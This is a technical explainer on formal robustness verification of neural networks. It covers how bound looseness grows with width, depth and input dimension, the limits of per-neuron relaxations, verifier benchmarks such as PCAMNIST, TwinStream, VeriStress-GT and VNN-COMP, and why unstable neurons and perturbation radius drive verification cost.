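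Depth loosens the bound more than width does. In a network of L layers whose narrowest inner layer has w neurons, τ is at most τ(w)^⌊L/2⌋. For six layers with 500 neurons in each inner layer, τ is at most 0.056³, so the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide. Scaling all the weights up or down doesn't change τ, because it affects both boxes equally.

Real networks contain ReLUs and have trained weights, so the theorem does not cover them. Mao and colleagues measured a local version of τ, for very small boxes, on a seven-layer convolutional network and wider and deeper variants of it. Before training, τ fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as in the theory. Training on adversarial examples barely raised τ. A four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a τ of 0.001 to 0.007, so its intervals were 140 to 1,000 times too wide. Only training that penalises wide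 intervals brought τ close to 1.

Zonotopes and backward linear bounds would be exact on the networks in the theorem, because they multiply the matrices before taking absolute values. All of their looseness comes from unstable neurons, so it grows much more slowly. Fingerhut and colleagues measured this looseness on networks trained to reproduce a wavy function of one input. For inputs within 0.05 of a starting point, they divided the width of the computed output range by the width of the range they found by sampling.

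| Layers | Interval bounds | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

The excess width grew from 8% to 44% for zonotopes and from 7% to 26% for CROWN, but it stayed near 0.2% for α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's slopes. Almost all of CROWN's growing error on these networks therefore came from poorly chosen slopes. However, a function of one input is an easy case, and tuning may help much less on an image classifier.

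The interval column improves with depth because of how Fingerhut and colleagues built the networks. Each network is the difference of two subnetworks that have no negative weights. This makes interval arithmetic exact inside each subnetwork, so it loses accuracy only at the final subtraction. The size of that loss depends on how training divided the function between the two subnetworks, and the deeper networks happened to divide it in a way that loses less. On ordinary networks of similar size, whose weights can have either sign, the zonotope figure followed the same trend as in the table, rising from 1.08 at two layers to 1.38 at eight.

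Depth loosens bounds more when the radius is larger. When Fingerhut and colleagues increased the radius about a hundredfold on the eight-layer networks, the zonotope range grew about 1,200-fold. The range for the special architecture grew slightly more slowly than the radius. They also looked for the smallest radius at which the special architecture gave a narrower range than a zonotope on an ordinary network. The median fell from 1.0 at three layers to 0.2 at four and 0.025 at six, but did not fall further at eight.

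The evidence on input dimension is weaker. With a radius of 0.5 on every input, the zonotope range was 1.65 times the sampled width with 2 inputs and 1.77 times with 20. It jumped to 152 times with 50 inputs and 360 times with 100. Fingerhut and colleagues call this an explosion, but at 50 and 100 inputs at least one of the five ordinary networks had not learned the function well, and by their own rule such cases should not count in comparisons. Sampling also misses more of the true range when there are many inputs, which inflates the ratio. The experiment supports slow growth up to 20 inputs.

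### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

Better slopes can improve a bound only by a limited amount. In the two-neuron example, the linear bound stopped working at a radius of 1/3, and even a linear program that uses both full triangles does no better.

Salman and colleagues proved that the same kind of limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes and the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues. All of them enclose each neuron's activation function separately, given only the limits on its sum, so none can give a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles, solved for every neuron. To measure how tight that bound is, Salman and colleagues solved these programs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, using more than 22 years of processor time.

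One of their networks was a small, ordinarily trained MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At a radius of 0.02, an exact method with a one-hour limit showed that between 10.2% and 13.5% of test images were misclassified or could be made so by a perturbation. A fast backward method could prove only that the share was at most 35.1%, and the full set of linear programs lowered this bound to 26.4%. So the network is robust on about 13% of the images, but no method in the family can prove it.

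They also compared the largest radius that each method could verify with the smallest at which an attack succeeded. The attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times larger on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times larger on CIFAR-10. These comparisons used only ten images from each dataset, and part of the gap may exist because the attack does not always find the nearest violating input. Networks trained specifically for this relaxation had much smaller gaps.

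Verifiers can get around the limit, because the triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a ReLU only when the verifier knows nothing about the ReLU's sum except its lower and upper bounds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still handles one neuron at a time but also uses the separate inputs that make up the sum, which rules out some combinations that the triangle allows. Its fast propagation method proved more than the best possible method in Salman and colleagues' family.

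SDP-CROWN builds information from a semidefinite program into a linear bound. It applies to queries that limit the Euclidean length of the whole input change instead of limiting each coordinate separately, so the allowed inputs form a ball of radius ρ. Ordinary bound propagation first encloses this ball in a box, whose corners in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

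Bounding each ReLU in a layer separately can make the bound on their total output much looser than necessary. Suppose the inputs z₁, …, zₙ to n ReLUs can lie anywhere in a ball of radius ρ around zero. Each input lies between −ρ and ρ, so the triangle's upper line is z/2 + ρ/2, and the bound on the total output contains the constant nρ/2. But ReLU(z) is exactly z/2 + |z|/2, and inside the ball the absolute values add up to at most √n·ρ. The constant can therefore be √n·ρ/2, which is √n times smaller, or 100 times smaller with 10,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues prove that √n is the largest possible improvement for a ball centred on zero. Their method keeps CROWN's slopes and recomputes only the constant, using one extra parameter per layer, so a bound takes little more computation than before.

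On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights, SDP-CROWN proved robustness for 63.5% of the images, at 73 seconds each. α-CROWN proved it for 2.5%. Adding branch and bound raised this only to 5%, and adding further constraints to 6%, at up to 289 seconds per image. Even a crude calculation, multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance, proved 47.5% in almost no time. Branch and bound can do little when the first bound is this loose. The √n improvement comes entirely from replacing the box with the ball, so it doesn't help with the more common queries in which the allowed inputs already form a box.

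## What happens to exact verification as width, depth and input dimension grow?

Counting multiplications shows how the computation for one bound grows, but no formula gives the number of subproblems for a particular query, so researchers have to measure it. The obvious way is to vary width, depth or input dimension, hold the others fixed and time a complete verifier. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of width or depth, because changing either means retraining the network, which then computes a different function.

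### PCAMNIST

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran this experiment in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, using networks that decide whether a handwritten MNIST digit is odd or even. Each network receives the first k principal components of the image instead of its pixels. These are the k weighted combinations of pixels that capture the most variation between images, and k can be any number up to 784. The property to verify is that, for every allowed input, the "odd" score exceeds the "even" score by at most a chosen amount. Adjusting that amount sets the worst-case margin.

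The resulting test set, PCAMNIST, varies one factor at a time around a base network with 10 inputs, four layers of 25 neurons and a margin of 1,000.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 5, 10, 25, 100, 500, 784 |
| Layers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Neurons per layer | 10, 15, 25, 50, 100 |
| Worst-case margin | twelve values from −10,000 to 10,000 |

Every verifier had two hours per query on one processor core. Verification took longer with more inputs and wider layers, and properties with a margin near zero were much harder to prove or disprove. Bunel and colleagues found the same trends in 2020, when they repeated the experiment with more verifiers. Neither paper draws a conclusion about depth.

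Almost all the verifiers followed the same trends, which Bunel and colleagues took as a sign that hard properties are inherently hard, not just hard for one method. The exception in 2020 was MIPplanet, whose run times were erratic, perhaps because the commercial solver it uses changes strategy with the size of the problem. MIPplanet passes the whole query to this solver as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1 for whether each neuron is off or on.

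Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from only 27 networks, and only 15 of those are different, because the margin tests reuse the base network. The width trend comes from five networks with one query each. The width comparison is fair, since test accuracy stayed near 96% from 10 neurons per layer to 100, so the wider networks took longer to verify without doing the task any better. Adding inputs, however, changed the task. Accuracy rose from 87.3% with 5 inputs to 98.8% with 500, so the networks with many inputs had also learned a more detailed function. A fixed margin of 1,000 may also mean different things for different networks, if some produce a much wider range of scores than others.

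### TwinStream

The 2020 paper also includes a set of small networks, TwinStream, on which size explains very little of the difficulty of verification. The set has 81 queries, one for every combination of three input dimensions (5, 10 and 25), three depths (2, 4 and 5 layers), three widths (5, 10 and 25 neurons) and three margins (1, 10 and 100). Each network consists of two identical copies of a random network that receive the same input. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds the margin. The final output therefore always equals the margin, so the property "the output is positive" is obviously true.

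It is not obvious to a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately. Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1. The difference between its output and its twin's is zero, but the relaxation combines the lower edges of one triangle with the upper line of the other:

max(0, z) − (z + 1)/2.

This falls to −0.5 at z = 0, and each pair of twins can add an error of this kind.

The verifiers that split on input ranges did worst on TwinStream, including BaBSB, which had done well on ACAS Xu. For verifiers that split on neurons, performance depended on what they computed after each split. If a neuron is off, its twin must be off too, so one split should settle both. BaBSR misses this effect because it chooses splits using a quick estimate that holds the other neurons fixed. reluBaB recomputes every neuron's limits with linear programs, which is accurate but slow. BaBSRL recomputes only one layer's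 limits this way and did better than both. MIPplanet outperformed all of these verifiers, although its results on PCAMNIST were erratic.

Bunel and colleagues caution that these random weights may not represent real uses. Trained networks do not contain exact duplicates, but neurons in the same layer can still be strongly correlated, which the neuron count does not measure.

### Many neurons, few inputs

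A network with few inputs can have thousands of neurons and still compute a fairly simple function. Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, built a verifier that exploits this for one architecture, the two-level lattice. Such a network computes N linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima:

f(x) = max over groups j of [ min over i in group j of ℓi(x) ].

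This form can represent the function of any ReLU network, although it may need more neurons to do so.

Checking whether the output can exceed a limit b is easy, because this requires all the linear functions in at least one group to exceed b at the same point, and a linear program can check each group. Checking whether the output can fall below a limit a is harder, because at least one function in every group must be below a, and with M groups of two functions there are 2^M ways to choose them. Each function is below a on one side of a hyperplane, so Fast BATLLNN checks the regions formed by the N hyperplanes instead of trying every choice. With two inputs and 64 functions there are at most 2,081 regions, even though the experiment's networks of this size had 16,384 neurons.

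Ferlez and colleagues compared Fast BATLLNN with three general verifiers on 240 lattice networks with two inputs and 256 to 16,384 neurons, with a time limit of 300 seconds. Fast BATLLNN settled all 240 queries in 17 seconds. Among the general verifiers, nnenum settled 193, PeregriNN settled 186, and α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, settled 153. The comparison handicapped the general verifiers. Most of them could not read the natural layout of a lattice network, so Ferlez and colleagues had to convert the networks to a form that gave each neuron many inputs it did not need. Even so, the result shows that thousands of neurons need not make a query hard if the verifier makes use of how they are connected.

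They also write that the general verifiers' times grew exponentially. Their evidence is a cactus plot, which does not show network size.

Fast BATLLNN shows its own limits on networks with 15 inputs. With that many inputs, 16 linear functions allow at most 65,535 regions, while 256 allow up to about 7 × 10^23. Ferlez and colleagues tested 20 networks at each size, and the verifier timed out more often as the number of functions rose to 256. Networks with 512 functions did not follow this trend, most likely because a lack of memory had forced the researchers to choose the properties to verify differently.

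Raising the input dimension from 1 to 30, while keeping 64 functions, increased the median time but caused no timeouts. This is weaker evidence of good scaling than it seems, because the procedure for choosing properties makes at least half of them false on average, and the search can stop at the first violation it finds. Ferlez and colleagues also suspect that their random networks stopped getting harder to verify beyond a certain dimension.

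### Queries with known answers

Measuring how hard proofs are requires properties that are known to be true. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) generate queries about such properties with a framework named VeriStress-GT. Each of its nine constructors builds networks around a mathematical reason for the property to hold, so an experimenter can make the network larger or its bounds looser without changing the answer.

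Troxell and colleagues generated 225 queries and ran five verifiers on a server with 32 CPU cores, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. The table shows how many queries each verifier proved. A dash means the verifier does not support that type of network.

| Constructor | Why the property holds | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on box | The first layers turn the whole box into one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
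| Exclusive pairs | At least one neuron in each pair is always on | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Input corners | The margin is lowest at a corner of the box | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Exact radius | An exact solver has computed the critical radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Contractive | Every layer shrinks changes in the input | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases | One neuron's output is never below its partner's | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
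| Softmax attention | Attention scores keep their largest entry | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Linear attention | One item keeps most of the attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Polynomial | The box stops just short of the decision boundary | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

Troxell and colleagues confirmed the polynomial queries by searching numerically for violations from 50 starting points. This is strong evidence but not a proof, so the results for these queries fall slightly short of what the paper's title claims.

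### Fifty harmless layers and a few awkward pairs

The constant-on-box networks are the largest in depth. For an input x that stays between two numbers α and β, the first layers compute

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β).

Both ReLUs are off throughout the range, so the result is always t. Later layers receive the same values whatever the input, so none of their neurons can be unstable. When Troxell and colleagues added up to 50 wide layers, four of the verifiers proved every query, in 3.6 to 5.6 seconds on average. Each bound takes longer to compute with the extra layers, but one bound is enough to prove a query.

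The exclusive-pair networks have only 2 to 128 pairs of neurons, followed by a few more neurons that combine them. The sums of each pair are

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where x₀ is the centre of the box, w a list of weights and γ a positive number. They add up to 2γ, so the larger of the two is always at least γ. The network takes the larger output in each pair, and its margin is the smallest of these values, so the property holds for every input. Now suppose that γ is 0.1 and w·(x − x₀) ranges from −1 to 1. Each sum then ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. A verifier that relaxes them separately allows both outputs to be zero at once, and it has to search to rule that out.

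The results depended heavily on the verifier. PyRAT proved all 14 queries in 21 seconds on average and α,β-CROWN proved 13, but NeuralSAT proved only 6 and Marabou 2. On the exact-radius queries, whose networks have at most 200 hidden neurons, NeuralSAT did better than PyRAT, proving 27 of 31 to PyRAT's 19. Some of those radii are 0.999 of the critical radius or closer, which makes even a small network difficult to verify. The change in order suggests that a query can be hard for one method but not for another. The verifiers in the PCAMNIST experiment probably agreed so well because they relied on similar relaxations.

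Paired biases work on the same principle as TwinStream. Two neurons share a weighted sum s but add different constants. If the constants are 0.1 and −0.1, the first output is never smaller than the second, but when s lies between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows the first output minus the second to be as low as −0.405. Each of the five verifiers failed on 10 to 15 of the 46 queries.

Depth helps verification in the contractive networks, which had 2 to 10 convolutional blocks. Each block multiplies the largest possible change by at most λ, which is below 1. With λ = 0.7, ten blocks reduce a change to less than 3% of its original size. The weight limit that guarantees this shrinkage also shrinks the boxes in interval arithmetic at least as much. A single pass of interval bounds should therefore prove these queries, and every verifier proved them all. Average times still ranged from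 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT, probably more because of the verifiers' methods and overheads than the difficulty of the proofs.

### A recent test of one factor at a time

Troxell and colleagues also ran an experiment much like PCAMNIST on the polynomial networks. These networks have one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron raises its sum to a fixed power, called the degree, instead of applying a ReLU. The base network has 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and degree 10. They ran α,β-CROWN on five queries at each setting, with a limit of 300 seconds.

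| Factor | Values | Timeouts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 50, 100, 200, 300 | none | 7.9 to 9.1 s |
| Hidden neurons | 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 | none | 6.1 to 7.9 s |
| Degree | 2 to 16 | none | 7.9 to 8.6 s |
| Degree | 18 | 1 of 5 | 68 s |
| Degree | 20 | 2 of 5 | 129 s |
| Degree | 22 | 3 of 5 | 188 s |

Verification time stayed close to 8 seconds with six times as many inputs and ten times as many neurons. This suggests that the verifier proved these queries with its first bounds or after very little search. If so, most of the 8 seconds was start-up time, and the experiment could not show growth in the number of subproblems. The results seem to conflict with those from PCAMNIST, probably because the two experiments measure different things.

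Timeouts distort the averages at high degree. At degree 22, the two successful runs took about 9 seconds each and the other three hit the time limit. Between degrees 16 and 22, more and more queries went from finishing almost immediately to timing out, rather than slowing gradually.

### The difficulty profile

To explain such differences, Troxell and colleagues describe each query by five numbers, called its difficulty profile. Estimating all five takes little compute and doesn't require running a complete verifier. Two of them use the gradient of the margin, the list of rates at which the margin changes with each input. The two-neuron network from the first section, with margin 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), is simple enough that we can calculate these numbers by hand.

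| Component | How to compute it | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | the lowest margin among sampled inputs | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Relative interval gap | (minimum margin − interval bound) / size of minimum margin | 0.67 | 4 |
| Unstable fraction | share of neurons that interval bounds leave unstable | 1 | 1 |
| Local-region complexity | log of the number of distinct gradients, after rounding, among the samples | log 4 | log 4 |
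| Effective gradient dimension | average of (sum of absolute gradient entries)² / (sum of squared entries) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The last component is about 1 if the margin responds to a single input and about r if it responds equally to r inputs. In the example, it is 1 where both neurons are on, 2 where only one is on and 0 where both are off, for an average of 1.25. Unlike the effective input dimension, it does not count inputs that may vary but do not affect the margin.

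In this example, only the first two components change with the radius, although verification takes just one interval bound at the smaller radius and two splits at the larger one.

Troxell and colleagues computed the profile for all their queries and for two older sets of image classifiers, and compared it with the timeouts. They found that the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small. A plausible reason is that if a layer of 1,000 neurons depends on only one input, each neuron switches at most once as that input varies. The neurons can all be unstable, but together they allow at most 1,001 on/off patterns instead of 2^1,000. A verifier that splits on the important inputs can then settle the query fairly quickly.

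But the finding is an average over very different constructors, and it has exceptions. The output of a TwinStream network never changes, so its gradient is zero everywhere, as is its effective gradient dimension. By this measure TwinStream should be easy even with many unstable neurons, yet it was hard for verifiers that split on inputs. The measure misses this difficulty because the gradient describes only the function the network computes, and the verifier has to work with the individual neurons. The input-corner queries also have an effective gradient dimension close to zero, but verifiers slowed down or timed out on them as the relative interval gap grew. Troxell and colleagues could widen that gap by making the weights larger, without adding neurons.

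### What the size measures stand for

Troxell and colleagues considered parameter count, layer count and the number of nonlinear neurons for the profile and rejected all three. Parameter count, they write, "does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones." That is true of their queries, but they designed several of the constructors to make it true. One builds networks that collapse the input to a point before 50 further layers, which ordinary trained networks don't do. Among networks with the same design and training, larger ones may well have more unstable neurons and looser bounds, in which case size would predict verification time.

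Width is arguably a better predictor of verification time than depth or input dimension. On PCAMNIST, wider networks took longer to verify at the same accuracy, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the additional ReLUs. But the number of neurons is only a proxy for the number of unstable ones, and a poor proxy when most neurons are stable, as in the constant-on-box networks, or when they come in correlated groups.

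Input dimension limits the number of directions in which the margin can change. Seven queries in the image set oval21 could each be proved by at most two of the five verifiers, and all seven had effective gradient dimensions above 1,000. Troxell and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to so many inputs makes them hard. An MNIST image cannot have a value that high because it has only 784 pixels, so effective gradient dimension may partly reflect input dimension here. For a gradient whose entries follow a bell curve, the expected value is about 64% of the number of inputs, or roughly 500 for an MNIST image and 1,960 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

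The evidence on depth is the weakest. The PCAMNIST paper draws no conclusion from the six depths it tests, and in two of Troxell and colleagues' constructions extra layers are harmless or even helpful. Mao and colleagues found that extra layers loosen interval bounds exponentially on ordinary networks. Such looseness can make a query hard. In a set of fully connected MNIST classifiers, the last 16 of 90 queries had relative interval gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, and Troxell and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to proving them. Layer count may therefore predict failure quite well on networks without special training, but measuring the gap directly is more reliable and still takes little compute.

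For networks of a given layout, parameter count reliably predicts the time and memory needed to compute one bound, but not how many bounds the verifier will need. None of these experiments includes a curve fitted to the number of subproblems, so they give no exponent for its growth with width, depth or input dimension.

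## Why are very small perturbation radii easy?

Unlike width and depth, the perturbation radius can be changed without training a new network. If the radius is small enough, few neurons can switch between on and off within the perturbation box, so the verifier has little or nothing to split, even if the network is very large.

### One linear calculation

If no neuron can switch inside the box, the network is affine there (a linear function plus a constant). *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on choosing which neurons to split, notes that such a query is easy to check.

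Let m be the correct class's lead over one rival and g the gradient of m at the starting point x₀. Inside the box,

m(x) = m(x₀) + g·(x − x₀),

and its lowest value is

m(x₀) − ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. If the lead is 2 and ‖g‖₁ is 50, the lead stays positive for every radius below 0.04, as long as no neuron can switch. With ten classes, nine of these calculations give an exact answer.

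For a neuron in the first layer, we can work out exactly when switching becomes possible. Its sum is z(x) = w·x + b, which by the same calculation ranges from z(x₀) − ε‖w‖₁ to z(x₀) + ε‖w‖₁ over the box. The neuron is therefore unstable exactly when

|z(x₀)| < ε‖w‖₁.

Interval arithmetic computes this same range, so *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses no slower method for the first layer. A deeper neuron obeys the same condition, with the gradient of its sum in place of w, as long as no earlier neuron can switch. If an earlier neuron can switch, the verifier has to rely on computed bounds, which may be loose.

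### How radius and input dimension combine

An idealised example shows how the radius and the number of inputs together determine the share of unstable neurons. Suppose that each neuron's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, then rescaled so that their squares add up to 1, and that the neurons' sums at x₀ follow a standard normal distribution. With d inputs, ‖w‖₁ is then close to √(2d/π), and the share of unstable neurons is the probability that a standard normal number lies within ε√(2d/π) of zero.

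With 784 inputs and a radius of 0.01, that threshold is 0.22 and about 18% of the neurons are unstable. With 150,528 inputs, as in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the threshold is 3.1 and about 99.8% are unstable.

| Radius ε | 784 inputs | 3,072 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 34% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

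The share depends only on ε√d, so multiplying the number of inputs by 192 has the same effect as multiplying the radius by about 14. These figures illustrate the formula and do not describe any trained network. They also assume that every neuron receives every input. A neuron in a convolutional layer may receive only 27 values, in which case the share would be about 3% for a radius of 0.01, however large the image.

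All neurons are stable only when the radius is tiny. With 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, we should already expect one unstable neuron at a radius of about 0.00006. Queries stay easy well above that radius because the total relaxation error shrinks faster than the radius. The limits of an unstable first-layer neuron are 2ε‖w‖₁ apart, so the vertical gap in its triangle is at most ε‖w‖₁/2. While few neurons are unstable, their number is also roughly proportional to ε, so the total error they add is roughly proportional to ε². Halving the radius cuts this error to about a quarter, but only halves the amount by which the margin can actually fall.

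A neuron whose sum is zero at x₀ is an exception, because it is unstable at every radius. Both neurons in the two-neuron example are like this, but one linear bound still proves the property for any radius below 1/3 because the margin at x₀ is large.

### Measured counts of unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, turns a query into a mixed-integer program with a 0/1 variable for each unstable neuron and none for the stable ones. When they increased the radius on three fixed MNIST networks trained to be robust at a radius of 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rose on all three. On one convolutional network it rose sharply just past 0.102, most likely because training had rewarded stability only up to 0.1.

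This sweep counted neurons and did not time the verifier. Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) give a hint about run times in *PEREGRINN*. They tested MNIST networks with 512 to 1,536 neurons at radii of 0.02 and 0.05. When they weakened parts of their verifier to see what each contributed, run times grew so long that they dropped the 0.05 radius for the two larger networks.

Tjeng and colleagues also measured verification times for five MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. In the table, "certified" means trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case error.

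| Network | Neurons | Unstable | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 8 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 2 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 136 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 87 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, certified | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 312 s |

All the figures except the neuron totals are averages per image. The network with 500 neurons took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064, and the true difference is larger, because 16% of the smaller network's queries hit the 1,200-second limit. The two small convolutional networks have the same layout, but the adversarially trained one had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons as the certified one and needed about 390 times as many subproblems. Unstable neurons may not account for all of this, because the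 verifier could also rule out more rival classes in advance on the certified network, an average of 6.6 against 3.1.

On that certified network, more than 95% of the images needed no splitting. Computing bounds took nearly all of the 3.5 seconds, and solving the resulting program took 0.08 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues then changed the neurons' limits but kept the network and the queries, and therefore the correct answers, the same. MIPVerify normally computes the limits for inputs inside the box. In this test it computed them for every possible image, and only then restricted the input to the box. The average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the average number of subproblems rose from 1.9 to 650. The extra work came entirely from the looser limits, which allowed the neurons a wider range of values than they could reach inside the box.

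### Training for stability

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to train networks to have fewer unstable neurons. The training loss includes a penalty for each neuron, −tanh(1 + l·u), which is high when the lower and upper limits on the neuron's input, l and u, have opposite signs and are far from zero. Of two MNIST networks that differed only in the use of this penalty, the one trained with it had 16% as many unstable neurons and took one sixty-fifth of the time to verify, but its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

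A simpler penalty on the absolute size of the weights also cut the unstable neurons in an adversarially trained network from 1,518 to 505, and the average solving time from 2,970 to 22 seconds. The times are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from 100 images with a one-hour limit and the second from 10,000 images with a two-minute limit. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to weights becoming zero, which leaves the solver with a smaller problem. The stability condition suggests a second reason, since the penalty directly reduces ‖w‖₁.

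Solving time depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. When Xiao and colleagues set the remaining tiny weights to zero, the average solving time fell from 22 to 12 seconds, although the number of unstable neurons fell only from 505 to 503. They also found that some queries with few unstable neurons still took a long time.

Neurons in later layers were more often unstable. After further pruning, the same network had on average 61 unstable neurons in its first layer (about 2% of the layer's neurons before pruning), 185 in its second (about 12%) and 32 in its third (about 32%). Interval arithmetic counted the unstable neurons in the first layer exactly, as the derivation predicts, but counted 70 in the third layer instead of 32.

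*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes a related training method that enlarges the region around each training image in which the network is linear. The method also made exact verification faster.

### A different network for each radius

Published tables often list results at several radii, but each row may describe a different network trained for that radius, as with Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks without the stability penalty.

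| Radius | Unstable neurons | Average solving time | Timeout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 278 | 6.4 s | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 198 | 9.4 s | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 161 | 11.8 s | 5.8% |

The number of unstable neurons falls as the radius grows, because training for a larger radius makes more neurons stable, but queries still take longer. Each remaining unstable neuron probably has wider limits and so a larger triangle. A larger radius also leaves more images close to being misclassified, which separately makes queries hard.

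In recent results, however, the smaller radius had more timeouts. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report timeout rates for α,β-CROWN on networks with certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at 2/255, 6.6% of 10,000 queries timed out. For the same architecture trained and tested at 8/255, 1.3% did. In a wider version, the rates were 14.3% at 2/255 and 1.3% at 8/255.

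This is partly because the 8/255 network classifies only 57% of the images correctly, compared with 84% for the 2/255 network, so fewer of its queries need a proof. Among correctly classified images, though, the rates are about 2.3% at 8/255 and 7.9% at 2/255. Training for the larger radius presumably made the network much easier to bound. Smaller radii are therefore reliably easier only when the network stays the same.

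The radius can also affect which method works best. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) concerns queries that compare a network's behaviour on related inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 1/256, two methods that split neurons individually each solved 16 queries, while a method that splits on the relation between neurons solved 5. At 3/256, the relational method did better. The network had many more unstable neurons than others of similar depth and layout, and each relational split improved the bounds only slightly.

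### Making neurons unstable on purpose

Training changes many things about a network at once, so comparing trained networks cannot isolate the effect of unstable neurons. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, comes closer to isolating it because it makes stable neurons in an existing query unstable without changing the function that the network computes. Kaulen and colleagues include Relusplitter among the 2025 competition's benchmarks.

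A small example shows how this is possible, although it need not be Relusplitter's exact construction. Suppose that a neuron's sum z lies between 1 and 3 for all allowed inputs, so the neuron is always on and outputs z. We can write the same output as

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both new neurons are unstable, because z − 2 and 2 − z range from −1 to 1. A verifier that relaxes them separately can no longer determine the output exactly. At z = 2, the relaxation allows any output from 1.5 to 2.5. The critical radius and the true worst-case margin are unchanged, but the relaxation gap is larger.

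This is the most direct evidence that unstable neurons themselves make verification harder. Li and Nguyen designed Relusplitter to produce harder queries, and the competition allows three times as long for the altered ones. The competition's published scores do not measure the size of the effect, because they combine altered queries with originals taken from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Vibecheck, solved all 120 queries. PyRAT proved 70 of the 96 true properties and NeuralSAT proved 84, and both found violations for all 24 false ones. The alterations should affect the search for violations much less, since the altered network gives the same output as the original for every input.

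### A network with 138 million parameters

VGGNet16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Stanley Bak proposed it as a competition benchmark, with queries that allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes queries with up to about 95,000 varying inputs, because queries with more caused problems for the software that read the files. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes queries with up to all 150,528 inputs varying.

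A one-pixel query is easy because the change affects very few neurons at first. The first layer applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels at every position in the image, so changing one pixel affects at most nine positions, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area spreads in later layers, but most early neurons keep exactly the same value throughout the query.

The verifier still has to compute bounds for a large network. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports an average of about 25 seconds to analyse a one-pixel change on VGGNet16, compared with about 2 seconds on a smaller CIFAR-10 network.

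In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGGNet16 queries, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. α,β-CROWN took about 9 to 13 seconds for each of the first twelve queries, similar to the 12.9 seconds it took for one query on an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons. The last three took about 1,050 to 1,100 seconds each.

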